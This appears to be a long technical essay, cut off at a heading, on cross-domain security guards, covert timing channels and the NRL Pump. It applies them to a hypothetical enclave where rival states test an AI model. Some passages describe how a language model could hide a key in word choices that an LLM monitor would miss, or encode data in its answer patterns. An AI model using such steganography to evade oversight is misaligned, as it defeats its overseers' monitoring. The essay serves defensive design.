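Suppose a Top Secret system reports a ship's position, and a NATO headquarters may have a less exact version. The message passes through the guard in these steps:

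1. **End the incoming connection.** An input module handles the sender's communications protocol and assembles the complete message from its segments. A different module will later open a separate connection to the recipient.
2. **Parse the message.** The guard looks up the specification for this format and splits the message into lines, the lines into fields and the fields into smaller parts. It checks each piece for permitted characters and length. The result is a plain list of field names and values.
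3. **Check the label.** The guard reads the message's classification and compares it with what the channel allows.
4. **Apply the field rules.** The guard makes a copy for each group of recipients and applies that group's rules, each of which has the form "if this condition holds, take this action". A rule can delete, replace or round a value. The guard also searches for "dirty words", such as secret code names. It can delete free text or send the message to an operator.
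5. **Check the result.** A separate component applies a second set of rules to verify that the first set did its work and that the new classification marking is correct.
6. **Relabel and rebuild.** The guard releases the message at its lower classification, writes the values out in the recipient's format and sends it.

The guard also keeps a log. The FORSCOM guard was already recording each release in an audit trail in 1981.

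The rules might change the ship's report as follows:

| Field | Arrives as | Rule | Leaves as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Top Secret | Replace after checking | Secret, releasable to NATO |
| Ship | F218 | Keep | F218 |
| Latitude | 54.1234 N | Drop two digits | 54.12 N |
| Longitude | 7.5678 E | Drop two digits | 7.56 E |
| Time | 11:04 | Keep | 11:04 |
| Sensor | Name of a secret sensor | Delete | (nothing) |
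| Remarks | Free text | Delete | (nothing) |

The second set of rules mainly guards against operators' slips. If an operator forgets to write the rule that deletes the sensor's name, the later check should stop the message. But operators derive both sets from the same written guidance, so an error in the guidance would pass both. Changes to either set generally need two people, one to make them and one to approve them. The two states could adopt this arrangement by appointing one person each.

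The design also keeps message format specifications in tables outside the program, so operators can add a format without new software. This saves time, but a mistake in a table could let through a field nobody meant to allow, so anyone examining the guard has to examine the tables too.

Isode's *Cross Domain Military Messaging* (2025) describes a similar commercial guard in current use. The guard converts each message to XML, a standard way of marking up the parts of a text, and accepts only messages whose security labels are on an approved list. For instance, a message marked "NATO SECRET" cannot go to a British secret network, but one marked "NATO SECRET RELEASABLE TO UK" can. Isode removes headers that would expose the names of computers on the sending side. The guard also sends no delivery reports back and gives no reason when it rejects a message, because replies could carry secrets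 or help someone probe the other network. The timing of replies can leak information too. The NRL Pump, described in the next section, addresses this problem.

Both designs rely heavily on the sender's label. If software on the secret side marks a Top Secret report as Secret, the guard may apply the wrong rules to it. DeLong and colleagues rejected a guard for the allied training system partly for this reason.

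### What two missing digits withhold

Dropping the last two digits of the latitude leaves 100 possibilities, from 54.1200 to 54.1299. If they are equally likely, the guard has withheld

log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits,

or about 13.3 bits for the two coordinates together. On the map, the recipient can place the ship in a box about 1.1 kilometres from north to south and 650 metres from east to west. The original report placed it in a box of about 11 metres by 6.5.

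The recipient may already know something that makes some positions more likely than others. If only one shipping channel crosses the box, the ship is probably in that channel, and the guard has withheld less information than calculated.

A series of reports can reveal most of what the rule was meant to protect, even if each report obeys it. A ship heading north at 20 knots takes about 108 seconds to cross the box. If the guard releases a report every ten seconds, the recipient sees the latitude change from 54.12 to 54.13 and knows that the ship has just crossed that line, to within about 100 metres. If the ship holds its course and speed, the recipient can then work out its later positions almost as accurately.

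To prevent this, the guard has to limit how often it reports or take earlier messages into account. Lockheed Martin's rules could store a value and retrieve it later, but rules that depend on history are harder to write and check. *Security Guards for the Future Web* (Reed, Bryson and colleagues, 2004) advised developers to avoid, where possible, web services that depend on earlier exchanges.

Test scores have the same weakness. If the two states agree to round a score of 0.8734 to 0.87, the evaluator can repeat the test with a few questions added or removed and see when the rounded score changes. The states therefore need to limit how many scores are released as well as how many digits each score has.

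### Why documents are harder to filter

A position report is easy to filter because its format defines what each field may contain. A latitude must be a number between 0 and 90, and anything else in that field is an error. A remarks field may contain almost anything, so a program has no comparable rule to apply. A search for "dirty words" will find a secret code name but miss a sentence that describes the same operation without naming it.

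Reed and colleagues at MITRE therefore recommended letting programs check XML messages if the designers of each format restricted it tightly enough, but still having people review ordinary web pages. They also wanted better tools to help reviewers work quickly.

Images are even harder to filter. The patent covers files that combine an aerial or satellite image with text and numbers describing it, some of them larger than two gigabytes. The guard leaves the image on disk, applies its rules to the text and numbers, and then sends the image on with the corrected data, without checking what the picture shows. Radiant Mercury has a separate review process for data without a fixed format.

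Documents can also contain text that a human reviewer does not see. In March 2005 US soldiers at a checkpoint near Baghdad airport shot and killed Nicola Calipari, an Italian intelligence officer who was escorting a freed hostage. The US military published its report on the shooting as a PDF, with the classified passages blacked out. Readers in Italy soon found that they could copy the blacked-out text and paste it into another program. The recovered text included soldiers' names and details of how the checkpoints worked.

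A PDF file is partly a list of drawing instructions. This one contained instructions to draw the words and then black boxes over them, so the words were hidden on the page but remained in the file.

No guard was involved in this release, but a watch officer looking at the pages on a screen could have made the same mistake. In December 2005 the NSA instructed staff, in *Redacting with Confidence*, to replace the sensitive words in the original document with harmless filler that preserves the layout, copy the result into a new file, and only then convert it to PDF. The new file matters because a word processor may keep deleted text, earlier versions and authors' names in the old one. The NSA later published guidance for guard developers on where each part of common file formats can hide data and what a filter should do about it.

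Many organisations avoid the difficulty by refusing documents. Isode's guard can carry PDF and Microsoft files, but the company expects many military customers to block them. The guard does not scan attachments for malware, which requires a separate program.

The two states should be at least as strict. A written report on the model's behaviour would be much more informative than a score, but neither state could be confident about what else it contained. A short form with numbers and yes-or-no answers would convey less than a report, but both states could check it.

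### Meaning hidden in permitted values

A message guard has the same limit as Rushby's censor, which could not stop hostile software from sending a code in valid headers. Suppose a Trojan horse on the ship's computer is designed to leak a 256-bit key. It makes the second decimal of the latitude even to send a 0 and odd to send a 1, and does the same with the longitude. This moves the reported position by about a kilometre at most. The guard receives a position that looks ordinary, drops the last two digits as usual, and releases a report that carries two bits of the key. At one report a minute, the key leaks in 128 minutes.

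A better parser would not help, because the message is valid. The rounding rule removed any code hidden in the digits it dropped. If the guard also dropped the second decimal, the Trojan horse would have to hide its code in the first, and the reported position would be wrong by as much as 11 kilometres, which someone with a radar might notice. Coarser values therefore help most when an independent observer can check them.

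In the enclave neither state can easily do so, because the evaluator does not know the correct score in advance. If State A's software can influence the last digit of the score, the evaluator cannot distinguish a coded digit from a genuine one. As a partial remedy, each state could write its own scoring program, and the guard could release a score only when the two programs agree. State A's model could still encode information in the pattern of questions it answers correctly, but the number of scores and their digits would limit how much.

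Free text gives the sender far more room to hide information. A writer who can choose between two equally good words once in each sentence can hide a 256-bit key in 256 sentences, and a language model could do this without making the text read oddly. Another language model could review the text faster than any Screener and would catch many careless disclosures, but it could not reliably recognise a code that the sender and receiver had agreed in private.

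### Filters with proofs

Programmers can at least prove that a filter applies its rules correctly. Landwehr described an early attempt, the Message Flow Modulator, which Don Good's group at the University of Texas wrote in Gypsy, a language designed for proofs. It received a stream of messages, removed some, altered others and passed on the rest. The group proved some of its properties and in 1981 was adapting it for a Navy system.

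Rockwell Collins, the avionics company that listed the NEAT requirements, later worked with the University of Minnesota on Guardol, a language for writing guards that David Hardin and colleagues presented in 2012. A developer writes the guard's rules in Guardol, along with the properties the guard should have. One tool translates the program into Ada, a language common in aviation, and another translates it into logic and tries to prove the properties automatically. Guardol handles tree-shaped messages, in which fields can contain other fields to any depth. In the main example, a guard applied a word filter throughout such a message, and the tools proved that no branch of an accepted message had escaped the filter. The proof did not cover whether the filter's list of forbidden words was a good one.

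Other researchers have concentrated on parsing, because the parser is the first part of a guard to handle hostile data. A mistake there could let an attacker take over the guard before it applies any rules. In 2019 a group led by Microsoft researchers published EverParse, which generates a parser from a description of a message format and proves that the parser never accesses memory it should not, that writing a message out and reading it back gives the original, and that each message has only one valid encoding.

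The third property also removes a way to hide data in a message. If a format lets a sender write the number seven as 7, 07 or 007, the choice can carry about 1.6 bits without changing the meaning. A guard that rebuilds every message using one fixed form for each value achieves the same result. Microsoft has since put parsers made with EverParse into Hyper-V, the software that runs virtual machines in its cloud, so the method works at high speed on real traffic.

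This approach has been hard to apply to complicated formats. In 2018 DARPA started SafeDocs, a programme to make documents safer to open, with PDF as a main example. PDF readers tolerate many kinds of malformed file and sometimes interpret them differently. A guard could therefore approve one version of a document while the recipient's software displays another.

A verified filter for a score in a fixed format is quite feasible. The format is far simpler than those EverParse already handles, and the AI proofs about existing software libraries suggest that verifying the filter would take only modest effort.

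### Weaknesses in working guards

Governments rarely publish flaws in the guards they use, so outsiders know more about general weaknesses than about particular failures. The blog post *Security Anti-Pattern*, by a developer of tools for building guards, describes a weakness that comes from logging. A guard might have four filters in a row, taking data from a Secret network to a Top Secret one. Each filter has to report to a logging program, and the logs have to end up on the Top Secret side. An attacker who takes over the first filter can therefore send malicious data through the logging program and bypass the other three filters.

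The developer blames the habit of building guards on operating systems that enforce the Bell–LaPadula rules, which let data flow upward by any route, whereas a guard must restrict it to one. His remedy is an "assured pipeline", in which each program may write only to the next and log entries pass through the same filters as the data. This is an intransitive policy, like the one for Rushby's encryption device. SELinux, a version of Linux with detailed access rules, can enforce it. The Navy moved Radiant Mercury to SELinux with version 6.0. It mainly cited the cost of its previous suppliers' products, but also speed and better security.

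Reed and colleagues pointed out a different weakness in "browse-down" guards, which let people on a secret network read web pages on a less secret one. Every page has to be requested, so a malicious insider can put secrets into the requests while appearing only to receive data. The group recommended tools to monitor for this.

Both weaknesses could appear in the enclave. The states will want a log in case they later disagree about a test, and a useful log would contain the questions and the model's answers. If either state can read it freely, the log will reveal more than the score does. They could keep it encrypted inside the machine, with a key that works only when both governments agree to use it. Requests are also a danger, because an evaluator that sees each score before choosing the next question can search for particular facts about the model. Fixing all the questions before the test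 begins would prevent that.

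## The NRL Pump and the cost of a reply

Isode's guard sends no delivery reports, so the sender never learns whether a message arrived. Many programs need that confirmation. A database that copies its records to another machine, for example, has to keep each update until the other machine confirms storing it. In the 1990s the US Naval Research Laboratory (NRL) looked for a way to return such confirmations from a secret network to a less secret one without letting them carry secrets.

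The Navy had an immediate use for the Pump in a system that tracked ships and helped to plan air strikes. *Improving Inter-Enclave Information Flow for a Secure Strike Planning Application* (Froscher, Goldschlag and colleagues, 1995) described how most sites ran two copies of the system, a less classified "Low" and a more classified "High". High's users needed Low's data, and the Bell–LaPadula rules allowed data to flow from Low to High. But most updates travelled by tape, and the two copies could give the same ship different track numbers. *Metric Methodology for the Creation of Environments and Processes* (Holmgren and Rich, 2003) described staff still carrying data to Top Secret computers on disks, each of which became Top Secret on arrival.

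A guard could have joined the two networks, but guards were expensive and usually needed a person to review traffic in either direction, as Goldschlag noted in *Several Secure Store and Forward Devices*.

### A link with no return path

The simplest alternative is a data diode, a link that physically cannot carry anything back. It is usually an optical fibre with a light source at one end and a detector at the other. The Navy sites already had a crude version, a serial cable without its return pin, which carried incoming messages from Low to High.

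Froscher and colleagues designed a one-way optical link as an interim solution. They called it "secure by inspection" because an examiner can see that it has no return path and need not trust any software. This would suit two rival states, whose inspectors could examine the same fibre. Such a link could carry the test score out of the enclave without letting anyone outside signal in, although a guard would still have to check the score.

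The disadvantage is that Low cannot find out about lost data, so it keeps sending even if High's computer crashes or runs out of space. Repeating each packet reduces the losses, and High can detect most of those that remain, but a person has to repair them. Kang and Moskowitz pointed out in *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication* (1993) that letting High read Low's memory directly has a similar drawback, because Low cannot tell when it may safely delete a message. A test score is short enough to send a hundred times, so the lack of a reply is much less of a problem for the two states than for a busy database.

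### A buffer that replies

A store-and-forward buffer makes delivery reliable. It accepts a message from Low, stores it, returns an acknowledgement and passes the message to High later. The acknowledgement contains nothing from High, and its timing does not depend on High while the buffer has room.

When the buffer is full, Low's next message has to wait until High removes one. A Trojan horse on High can therefore stop accepting messages until the buffer fills, then send a 0 by waiting 1 millisecond before removing a message, or a 1 by waiting 2 milliseconds. Its partner on Low reads the bits by timing the acknowledgements.

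The capacity of such a channel is the highest rate at which it can carry information reliably. To calculate it, let the two response times be t₁ and t₂, and let N(k) be the number of different sequences of replies that take exactly k milliseconds. Every sequence ends with one of the two replies, so

N(k) = N(k − t₁) + N(k − t₂).

With replies of 1 and 2 milliseconds, High can send five different sequences in 4 milliseconds (1-1-1-1, 1-1-2, 1-2-1, 2-1-1 and 2-2) and 89 in 10 milliseconds. A choice among 89 conveys log₂ 89, or about 6.5 bits. Over longer periods N(k) grows in proportion to xᵏ, where x is the positive solution of

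x^(−t₁) + x^(−t₂) = 1,

and the capacity is log₂ x bits per millisecond.

For replies of 1 and 2 milliseconds, the equation becomes x² = x + 1. Its solution is about 1.618, the golden ratio, which gives 0.69 bits per millisecond, or about 690 bits per second. That is nearly seven times the rate the Department of Defense considered high. To reach the full rate, High has to use the short reply about 62% of the time. Using both replies equally would give 667 bits per second. Kang and Moskowitz also showed that adding replies of 3 milliseconds, 4 milliseconds and so on raises the limit towards 1,000 bits per second.

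### Noise and fewer replies

Other activity on the machines can disturb the signal. Moskowitz, Greenwald and Kang (1996), in *An Analysis of the Timed Z-channel*, studied a channel in which a short reply sometimes arrives late and looks like a long one, while long replies always arrive correctly. Suppose a short reply arrives on time with probability p. For replies of 1 and 2 milliseconds, the equation for x becomes

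a·x^(−1) + x^(−2) = 1, where a = 2^(−h(p)/p)

and h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which measures the uncertainty that the noise adds. Without noise, p and a both equal 1 and the equation is the same as before.

| Short replies that arrive late | x | Capacity (bits per second) | Time to leak a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.618 | 694 | 0.37 seconds |
| 1 in 10 | 1.407 | 493 | 0.52 seconds |
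| 1 in 2 | 1.133 | 180 | 1.4 seconds |

This kind of noise is a weak defence on its own, because the two Trojan horses can correct for it with an error-correcting code.

Sending fewer replies reduces the capacity more. If Low sends its messages in batches and gets one reply per batch, after either 100 or 200 milliseconds, the capacity falls a hundredfold to 6.9 bits per second. This assumes that High can choose only between those two delays. If High can delay the reply by any whole number of milliseconds from 100 upwards, and Low can measure the delay exactly, the limit is about 49 bits per second. A designer therefore has to control how precisely replies are timed as well as how many are sent.

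The two states could have the evaluator load all its questions as one file, so that the machine needs to return only one acknowledgement, and fix the time of that acknowledgement in advance, as with the score. The evaluator then learns at most one bit, namely whether the acknowledgement came.

### How the Pump works

A database that sends updates all day cannot wait for one reply at the end. Kang and Moskowitz designed the Pump for this kind of traffic. It is a store-and-forward buffer with a random delay before each acknowledgement, and the average delay depends on how fast High has been working. It handles each message as follows:

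1. Low sends a message and keeps its own copy.
2. The Pump's low side puts the message in a buffer that holds n messages. If the buffer is full, it waits for a space.
3. The low side picks a random delay. The average delay is High's recent average response time, minus the fixed time that any acknowledgement takes and the expected wait for space in the buffer.
4. When the delay ends, the low side sends the acknowledgement. Low deletes its copy and sends the next message.
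5. Meanwhile, the Pump's high side sends the oldest message in the buffer to High and measures how long High takes to reply. If High reports an error or does not reply, the Pump sends the message again.
6. The high side updates the average of High's last m response times, which the low side uses in step 3.

The Pump writes every acknowledgement itself, often before High has received the message. Low can still delete its copy safely if the Pump's buffer survives a power cut.

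Matching Low's pace to High's keeps the buffer from filling. The channel is fastest when the buffer is full, because Low can then measure High's individual response times. Acknowledgements that came back much faster than High could work would fill the buffer, while much slower ones would leave High idle.

Suppose High normally takes 10 milliseconds per message, any acknowledgement takes at least 1 millisecond, and the average covers 100 messages. The random delay then averages 9 milliseconds. If a Trojan horse makes High take an extra 100 milliseconds on one message, the average rises by only 1 millisecond. Low would have to detect this change even though the mean of 100 random delays varies by about 0.9 milliseconds by chance. Sending that one bit takes High about a second, and Low may well misread it.

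The delays follow an exponential distribution, in which short delays are common and there is no maximum. Kang and Moskowitz rejected delays spread evenly up to some limit, because any acknowledgement arriving after that limit would reveal to Low that High had caused the delay. A real device has to stop waiting eventually, but they thought the cut-off could be very long.

### How much the Pump leaks

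Kang and Moskowitz considered three ways a pair of Trojan horses could attack the Pump. In the first, High replies quickly m times to lower the average, stalls so that the buffer fills, and then sends one signal through the length of its next reply. If each quick reply takes time d, one signal takes at least (2m + 1)d. In the second, High keeps signalling after the buffer has filled, but the average has risen by then, so each further signal needs a delay of at least m × d. In the third, High tries to signal by changing the average itself, without filling the buffer.

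They concluded that the Pump divides the worst-case leakage of a plain buffer by at least the number of messages the buffer holds. If an acknowledgement takes at least 1 millisecond, the limit on leakage falls from 1,000 bits per second to 10 with a 100-message buffer, and to 1 with a 1,000-message buffer. The average has to cover at least as many messages as the buffer holds.

This limit is less certain than the formula for two response times. Kang and Moskowitz did not fully analyse the third attack and wrote only that they "feel" the limit holds for it. They also counted one bit per signal. A High program with many distinguishable delays could send more, so the result depends on noise making the delays hard to tell apart. The 1993 paper contains calculations but no measurements.

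Ogurtsov, Orman and colleagues (1997), in *Experimental Results of Covert Channel Limitation in One-Way Communication Systems*, called the Pump "very hard to analyze". In their alternative, the Quantized Pump, the high side sends the low side exactly one bit every T seconds to make it accept data faster or more slowly. Leakage through this path cannot exceed 1/T bits per second, whatever Trojan horses are used. They tried three meanings for the bit, and the choice affects both speed and buffer size. The buffer sizes below are for a link with a top speed of 1 megabyte per second, a step of 10 kilobytes per second and one bit every 10 seconds.

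| Version | What the bit tells the low side | Throughput compared with a plain buffer | Largest buffer needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Speed up or slow down by one step | 100% | 505 megabytes |
| Logarithmic | Speed up by one step, or slow down by twice as much as last time | 90% | About 57 megabytes |
| Linear | Speed up by one step, or stop | 45% | 10 megabytes |

At one bit every 10 seconds, a 256-bit key would take about 43 minutes to leak. Even the largest of these buffers is trivial today, so the basic version now has little disadvantage. Two rival states would have good reason to prefer it to the original Pump, because each could check the limit by counting bits, without having to predict what the other's programs might try.

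*Covert channel detection using Information Theory* (2011) raises a different objection, that the Pump slows honest users without closing the channel. Kang and Moskowitz had written that an honest system incurs almost no penalty. Both descriptions can be accurate. If Low sends 50 messages in a burst and High needs 10 milliseconds for each, High finishes after about half a second with either the Pump or a plain buffer. But a plain buffer with enough room would release Low after 50 milliseconds, while the Pump would make Low wait for most of the half-second.

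### The network version

The first design had one sender and one receiver. *Design and Assurance Strategy for the NRL Pump* (Kang, Moore and Moskowitz, 1997) describes a version for networks, in which many programs share one box. Each connection has one process that communicates only with Low and another that communicates only with High. In normal operation, messages pass from the Low process to the High process, and only two numbers pass back: the moving average and the count of messages in the buffer. An examiner looking for leaks can concentrate on those two numbers.

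Low can also send several messages before the first acknowledgement arrives. The Pump picks a release time for each acknowledgement, sorts the times and sends the acknowledgements in the same order as the messages.

Programs called wrappers translate between the Pump and ordinary software. For the Navy's databases, the wrapper on Low's side imitates the remote database and confirms each update once the Pump has accepted it. Nobody has to trust the wrappers to keep High's secrets, because they run outside the Pump. But the arrangement works only for applications that need no reply beyond an acknowledgement, so an evaluator that needs to see each answer before choosing its next question could not use it.

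### Small messages and blocked connections

The network Pump leaks in another way when a connection fails. If High disconnects, the Pump releases all the waiting acknowledgements at once and tells Low that the connection has closed. A Trojan horse on High can therefore send a signal by disconnecting. Kang and colleagues limited this by enforcing a minimum time before reconnection and logging connections that fail often. They estimated that each connection would leak about one bit per interval. With 20 connections and an interval of one minute, a 256-bit key would leak in 13 minutes, but an administrator would probably notice the repeated failures in the log.

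An administrator would have much more trouble noticing a single disconnection, which looks like an ordinary fault. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, had already warned that capacity is a poor measure of danger when the secret is short. They described a channel whose first bit takes 1 unit of time, its second 2, its third 4, and so on. Sending n bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 units, so the long-run rate falls towards zero and the channel's capacity is zero, yet the first four bits arrive without error in 15 units. They proposed a "small message criterion" that also accounts for a message's length and how accurately it arrives.

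Some of the two states' secrets fit in a single bit. For example, one bit could tell the model owner whether a test contains questions about biological weapons. A limit of one bit per second would not protect that fact, so the states would have to restrict rare events, such as crashes and restarts, as carefully as routine replies.

The Pump was also vulnerable to denial of service, because a program on Low could open connections until there was no room for others. The network version therefore accepted only registered addresses and listed pairs of programs. One program could still pose as another, because the Pump did not use digital signatures to verify which program was connecting, mainly because signing every message would have been slow.

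High can also slow Low down by working slowly, because the Pump is designed to follow High's pace. Nobody gains much by doing this inside one navy, but in the enclave a state could use it as another way to stall a test. NRL's remedy was an administrator, cleared for High's data, who could cut idle connections, but neither state would accept the other's official in that role.

### Ten years without an easy certificate

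NRL had working prototypes by 1995, and Froscher and colleagues planned to use the Pump at the Navy's ship-tracking sites. They designed the optical link as a stopgap because they expected the Pump's accreditation to take a long time. By then, organisations were using such links in many secure applications.

In 2003 the Pump still had to be certified, and two naval officers, Holmgren and Rich, wrote a proposed protection profile for it at EAL 5. In *The Pump*, Kang, Moskowitz and Chincheck (2005) reviewed more than ten years of work and reported difficulties with both manufacturing and certification. Radiant Mercury does a more complicated job but reached hundreds of sites, so technical simplicity was not enough to get a device into wide use.

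Holmgren and Rich also assumed that everyone who developed or maintained the Pump would have sufficient clearance. Two rival states could not make that assumption about each other's engineers.

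## The NSA's Raise the Bar regime and the ways data went around guards

The Pump did one simple job, but after ten years it still had no easy way to get certified. The United States has since made one office responsible for approving guards, the NSA's National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office, whose security requirements are called Raise the Bar. The requirements are demanding, and a new guard can take years to meet them. Yet in two well-documented breaches of the military's secret network, people carried the data past the guards on thumb drives and discs.

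### Who approves a guard

The office's legal basis changed in June 2026, when the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) rescinded a 1990 presidential directive and the White House's *National Security Memorandum/NSM-8* (2022). NSM-8 had named the office and required the NSA to run its testing programme. The NSA's director is still the "National Manager" for national security systems, broadly those that handle classified information or support military and intelligence work. The director still tests guards, but now sets their requirements through the Committee on National Security Systems, where the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the White House budget office also have seats.

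This affects guards already in service. Under the 2022 memorandum, agencies had to keep an inventory of their guards, archive the logs, install the latest authorised patches and report their progress towards Raise the Bar. The new memorandum gave the committee 90 days to decide which of the NSA's earlier directives to keep, so each of those duties continues only if the committee has adopted it.

The 2026 memorandum also covers technical ways to separate classification levels on a single system. The NSA has had no protection profile for separation kernels since 2011, and this wording would let it set requirements for them again.

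Everyone in this chain answers to the US president, who can settle disputes between them, whereas the two states in the enclave have no common superior.

### When Raise the Bar began

Public sources date the start of Raise the Bar from 2016 to 2019, mostly because they refer to different events. *Cross-Domain Solutions*, a page from the defence electronics supplier Mercury, puts its start in 2016. The U.S. Army's *Army Cross Domain Solution Assessment and Authorization Policy* (2024) dates a "revised" strategy to November 2017. Green Hills Software gives 2018 for the first published standards. According to Adam, the office was operating by 2017 and formally opened on 15 February 2019, replacing an earlier one.

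These dates are consistent. The initiative probably began in 2016, took its present form in November 2017 and produced its first standards in 2018, before the office had formal status. The 2016 date is the least certain because it comes from one supplier, but the Army's word "revised" implies an earlier version.

Adam's February 2024 briefing describes the requirements as updated every year to deal with new threats, technologies and vulnerabilities. That schedule may have slipped, since the briefing and the Army's 2024 policy both cite the "2021" release, in a version dated July 2022.

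Officials also differ on how binding the requirements are. In the talk *Birds of a Feather*, Bachicha (2022), an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, called them a list of recommended guidelines, but the Army orders its units to follow them strictly.

### From request to connection

A guard has to be on the office's approved list, known as the baseline, before an agency can connect it to the Defense Department's classified networks, though Top Secret intelligence networks may use a different process. The Army's copy of the list is on SIPRNet, the department's secret network. An Army unit that wants a guard goes through these steps:

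1. A colonel, or a civilian of similar rank, signs the request and commits money to buy and maintain the guard.
2. The Army's cross-domain office confirms that the unit needs one and sponsors the request.
3. Two Defense Department bodies approve it. The unit may not buy anything before then.
4. One official accepts the risk of operating the guard, and another accepts the risk of connecting it to the network.

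A laboratory attacks and examines a guard before it joins the baseline. Adam distinguishes a full assessment, which covers every feature whether or not the customer plans to use it, from a "delta" assessment, which covers everything changed since the last test. A "regression" assessment checks the repairs made after either one. Testers then examine the guard again where it will operate, or where staff configure it before delivery. Officials estimate the risk before installation and reassess it afterwards. A running guard needs routine patches and a new accreditation every year.

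*NCDSMO Certified XD Vision*, an announcement by the guard manufacturer Owl Cyber Defense, describes months of laboratory work, including penetration testing. Adam therefore advises agencies to buy an existing guard or modify one if they can. Building a new guard takes at least two to five years and costs millions of dollars. The guard at the enclave's exit would be new, though much simpler than most.

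The Army can accredit a guard once for a type of vehicle, such as the Abrams tank, and then record how many copies are in use. Two states that wanted several enclaves could do the same, provided each could confirm that the copies matched.

### Accreditors who cannot speak freely

Loughry (2014), in *Security Test and Evaluation of Cross Domain Systems*, studied two versions of a guard. The first failed to get through a Common Criteria evaluation, and the second passed a US military certification. He blamed part of the cost of testing on overlapping responsibilities, and part on managers who confused several layers of defence with several organisations testing the same thing. Two rival states could not save money by cutting the duplicate tests, because neither would accept the other's results.

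Loughry's work on accreditors applies more directly to the enclave. Each accreditor represents a data owner and decides whether that owner can accept the remaining risk. Accreditors on different sides of a guard know things about their own networks that they may not tell each other, so their decisions act as signals. Loughry reported at least one covert channel in such arrangements.

An accreditor's decision could leak a secret. Suppose State B's accreditor has raised no objection to a design for months and then rejects it without explanation. State A can infer that State B has just found a flaw, and may guess its location from what the accreditor was examining that week. Fixed decision dates would hide some of this, but State A would still learn something from a refusal.

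### What the public rules guard against

The full requirements are not public, but suppliers and related federal standards reveal several of the rules.

Raise the Bar calls for filtering everything at least twice with independent software. The matching federal control, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-4(27) Redundant/Independent Filtering Mechanisms*, gives the example of two JPEG filters that use code libraries from different vendors. An attacker who knows of a bug in one library may build an image that takes over the first filter, but the second filter reads the same image with different code, which probably lacks that bug.

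If each filter missed one malicious file in 1,000 and their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss the same file only once in a million. Real programs do worse, because inputs that are hard for one programmer tend to be hard for others. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs that students had written separately from one specification, and found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. A second filter is still worth having, but multiplying the two error rates doesn't give a reliable estimate of how often both will fail.

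Another rule, described in Owl Cyber Defense's *Secure Data Sharing Over High Threat Networks*, requires all traffic to or from a "high-threat" network to cross a data diode or similar one-way hardware. Two-way exchange therefore needs two links, one in each direction. An attacker who takes over the software on the inbound link gets no reply through it, which makes it much harder to explore the network beyond. Filters still have to catch malicious content travelling in the permitted direction. Owl sells data diodes, so it has an interest in emphasising this rule. Owl lists both the Internet and a coalition partner's network as possible high-threat networks, so a rival's test program would certainly qualify.

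The filters must also be always invoked and non-bypassable, as in the NEAT requirements for MILS. These two requirements are meant to prevent detours like the one through a guard's logging program. Suppliers call the full set of requirements RAIN, for redundant, always invoked, independent and non-bypassable.

Guards in vehicles, aircraft and satellites also need active protection against tampering and shielding to contain stray radio signals that could reveal data. These rules are meant for guards that an enemy might capture or eavesdrop on from nearby, so they are a better model for an enclave in State A's building than the rules for a guard in a locked American office.

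The Raise the Bar requirements accept a limited number of design patterns. The US Air Force Research Laboratory says its own guard uses one of them, on a page titled *X-ARBITOR*. Owl Cyber Defense welcomed the stricter rules in *A Brief Note on Raise the Bar and One-Way Transfer*, but expected more complex designs, changes in cost and performance, and the departure of some vendors.

Adding filters to a guard does not help much if the operating system under them is weak. Franco, a computer scientist at the University of Cincinnati, criticises current guards for relying on "sub-optimal" trusted computing bases. A separation kernel is one possible remedy. Collins Aerospace built a guard for a US Navy combat-training system on INTEGRITY-178 tuMP, the multicore successor to the kernel that the NSA certified in 2008. Green Hills calls the newer kernel the only real-time operating system to have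 been part of a successful Raise the Bar certification. American testers can therefore still examine a separation kernel as part of a guard, but their approval covers the Collins guard and does not certify the kernel for general use.

### Restricted rules for exported guards

The requirements apply to every guard the United States sells abroad, but the NSA keeps its library of standards on Intelink, a set of restricted government networks. A foreign buyer can therefore receive a guard built to rules it cannot ordinarily read. The NSA may make agreements with foreign governments and could share more with a close ally, but a rival could not check what the label "Raise the Bar compliant" covered.

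Britain and Australia publish more of their guidance. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has a public set of principles for cross-domain solutions, and Everfox's *Cross Domain Solutions*, a guard manufacturer's page, offers customers help with both those principles and Raise the Bar. The British centre has also published a design for importing files safely:

1. A program on the less trusted side converts each file into a much simpler format. The design accepts that an attacker might take over this program.
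2. The simplified data crosses a one-way link.
3. A small checker on the other side confirms that the data follows the simple format exactly, and rejects anything that does not.

The American control calls for two good filters for each type of data, while the British design is meant to make the data so simple that one small checker can be trustworthy. The British design suits the enclave better, because two rival states are more likely to agree on a small checker than on two large filters. However, it does not remove information hidden in valid values, such as the last digit of a score.

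Under Australia's public *Information Security Manual*, a guard should have separate upward and downward paths, with independent components enforcing security on each. Agencies should also consult the Australian Signals Directorate, the NSA's counterpart, before they introduce a guard, and follow its directions. Australia publishes more of its rules than the NSA does, but still leaves the final decision to one national agency.

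### What testers have disclosed

Official findings about outdated or unapproved guards are limited. The most direct is a sentence in the Army's 2024 policy that describes past guards as "deficient" in their development, deployment and use, without naming any or giving a number. The same policy requires staff to report a non-compliant guard at once, but the guard can stay in use if the two Defense Department bodies allow it. The 2022 memorandum had asked agencies to identify any lack of funds that kept them from complying, so the White House evidently expected to find non-compliant guards.

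The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, has raised concerns about guards but has not published its findings. FCW's *Combatant commands vulnerable to cyber attacks* (2017) reported that the office had called for more testing of older systems, including guards, that could introduce vulnerabilities. During the 2017 fiscal year, DOT&E was still researching techniques and tools for testing guards realistically. DOT&E's *Cybersecurity*, a chapter on the following year, mentions assessments of cross-domain solutions but omits the results because they are classified.

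The Army policy's list of references includes a 2023 NSA emergency directive on reducing the risk of guards connected to "Internet Accessible Networks". The directive's text is restricted, but under the rules of the time the NSA could issue one only in response to a known or reasonably suspected problem that posed a substantial threat, or to intelligence that an adversary could attack and intended to. The NSA must therefore have had a serious reason to worry about some guards in 2023, though it is not public whether anyone had broken through one.

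These scraps suggest real weaknesses in older guards, but they do not show how often guards have failed. Attackers usually avoid a strong barrier when they can. DOT&E reported that in its exercises, the military's own red teams preferred stolen passwords and other credentials to software flaws, partly because defenders were less likely to notice.

### Thumb drives in 2008

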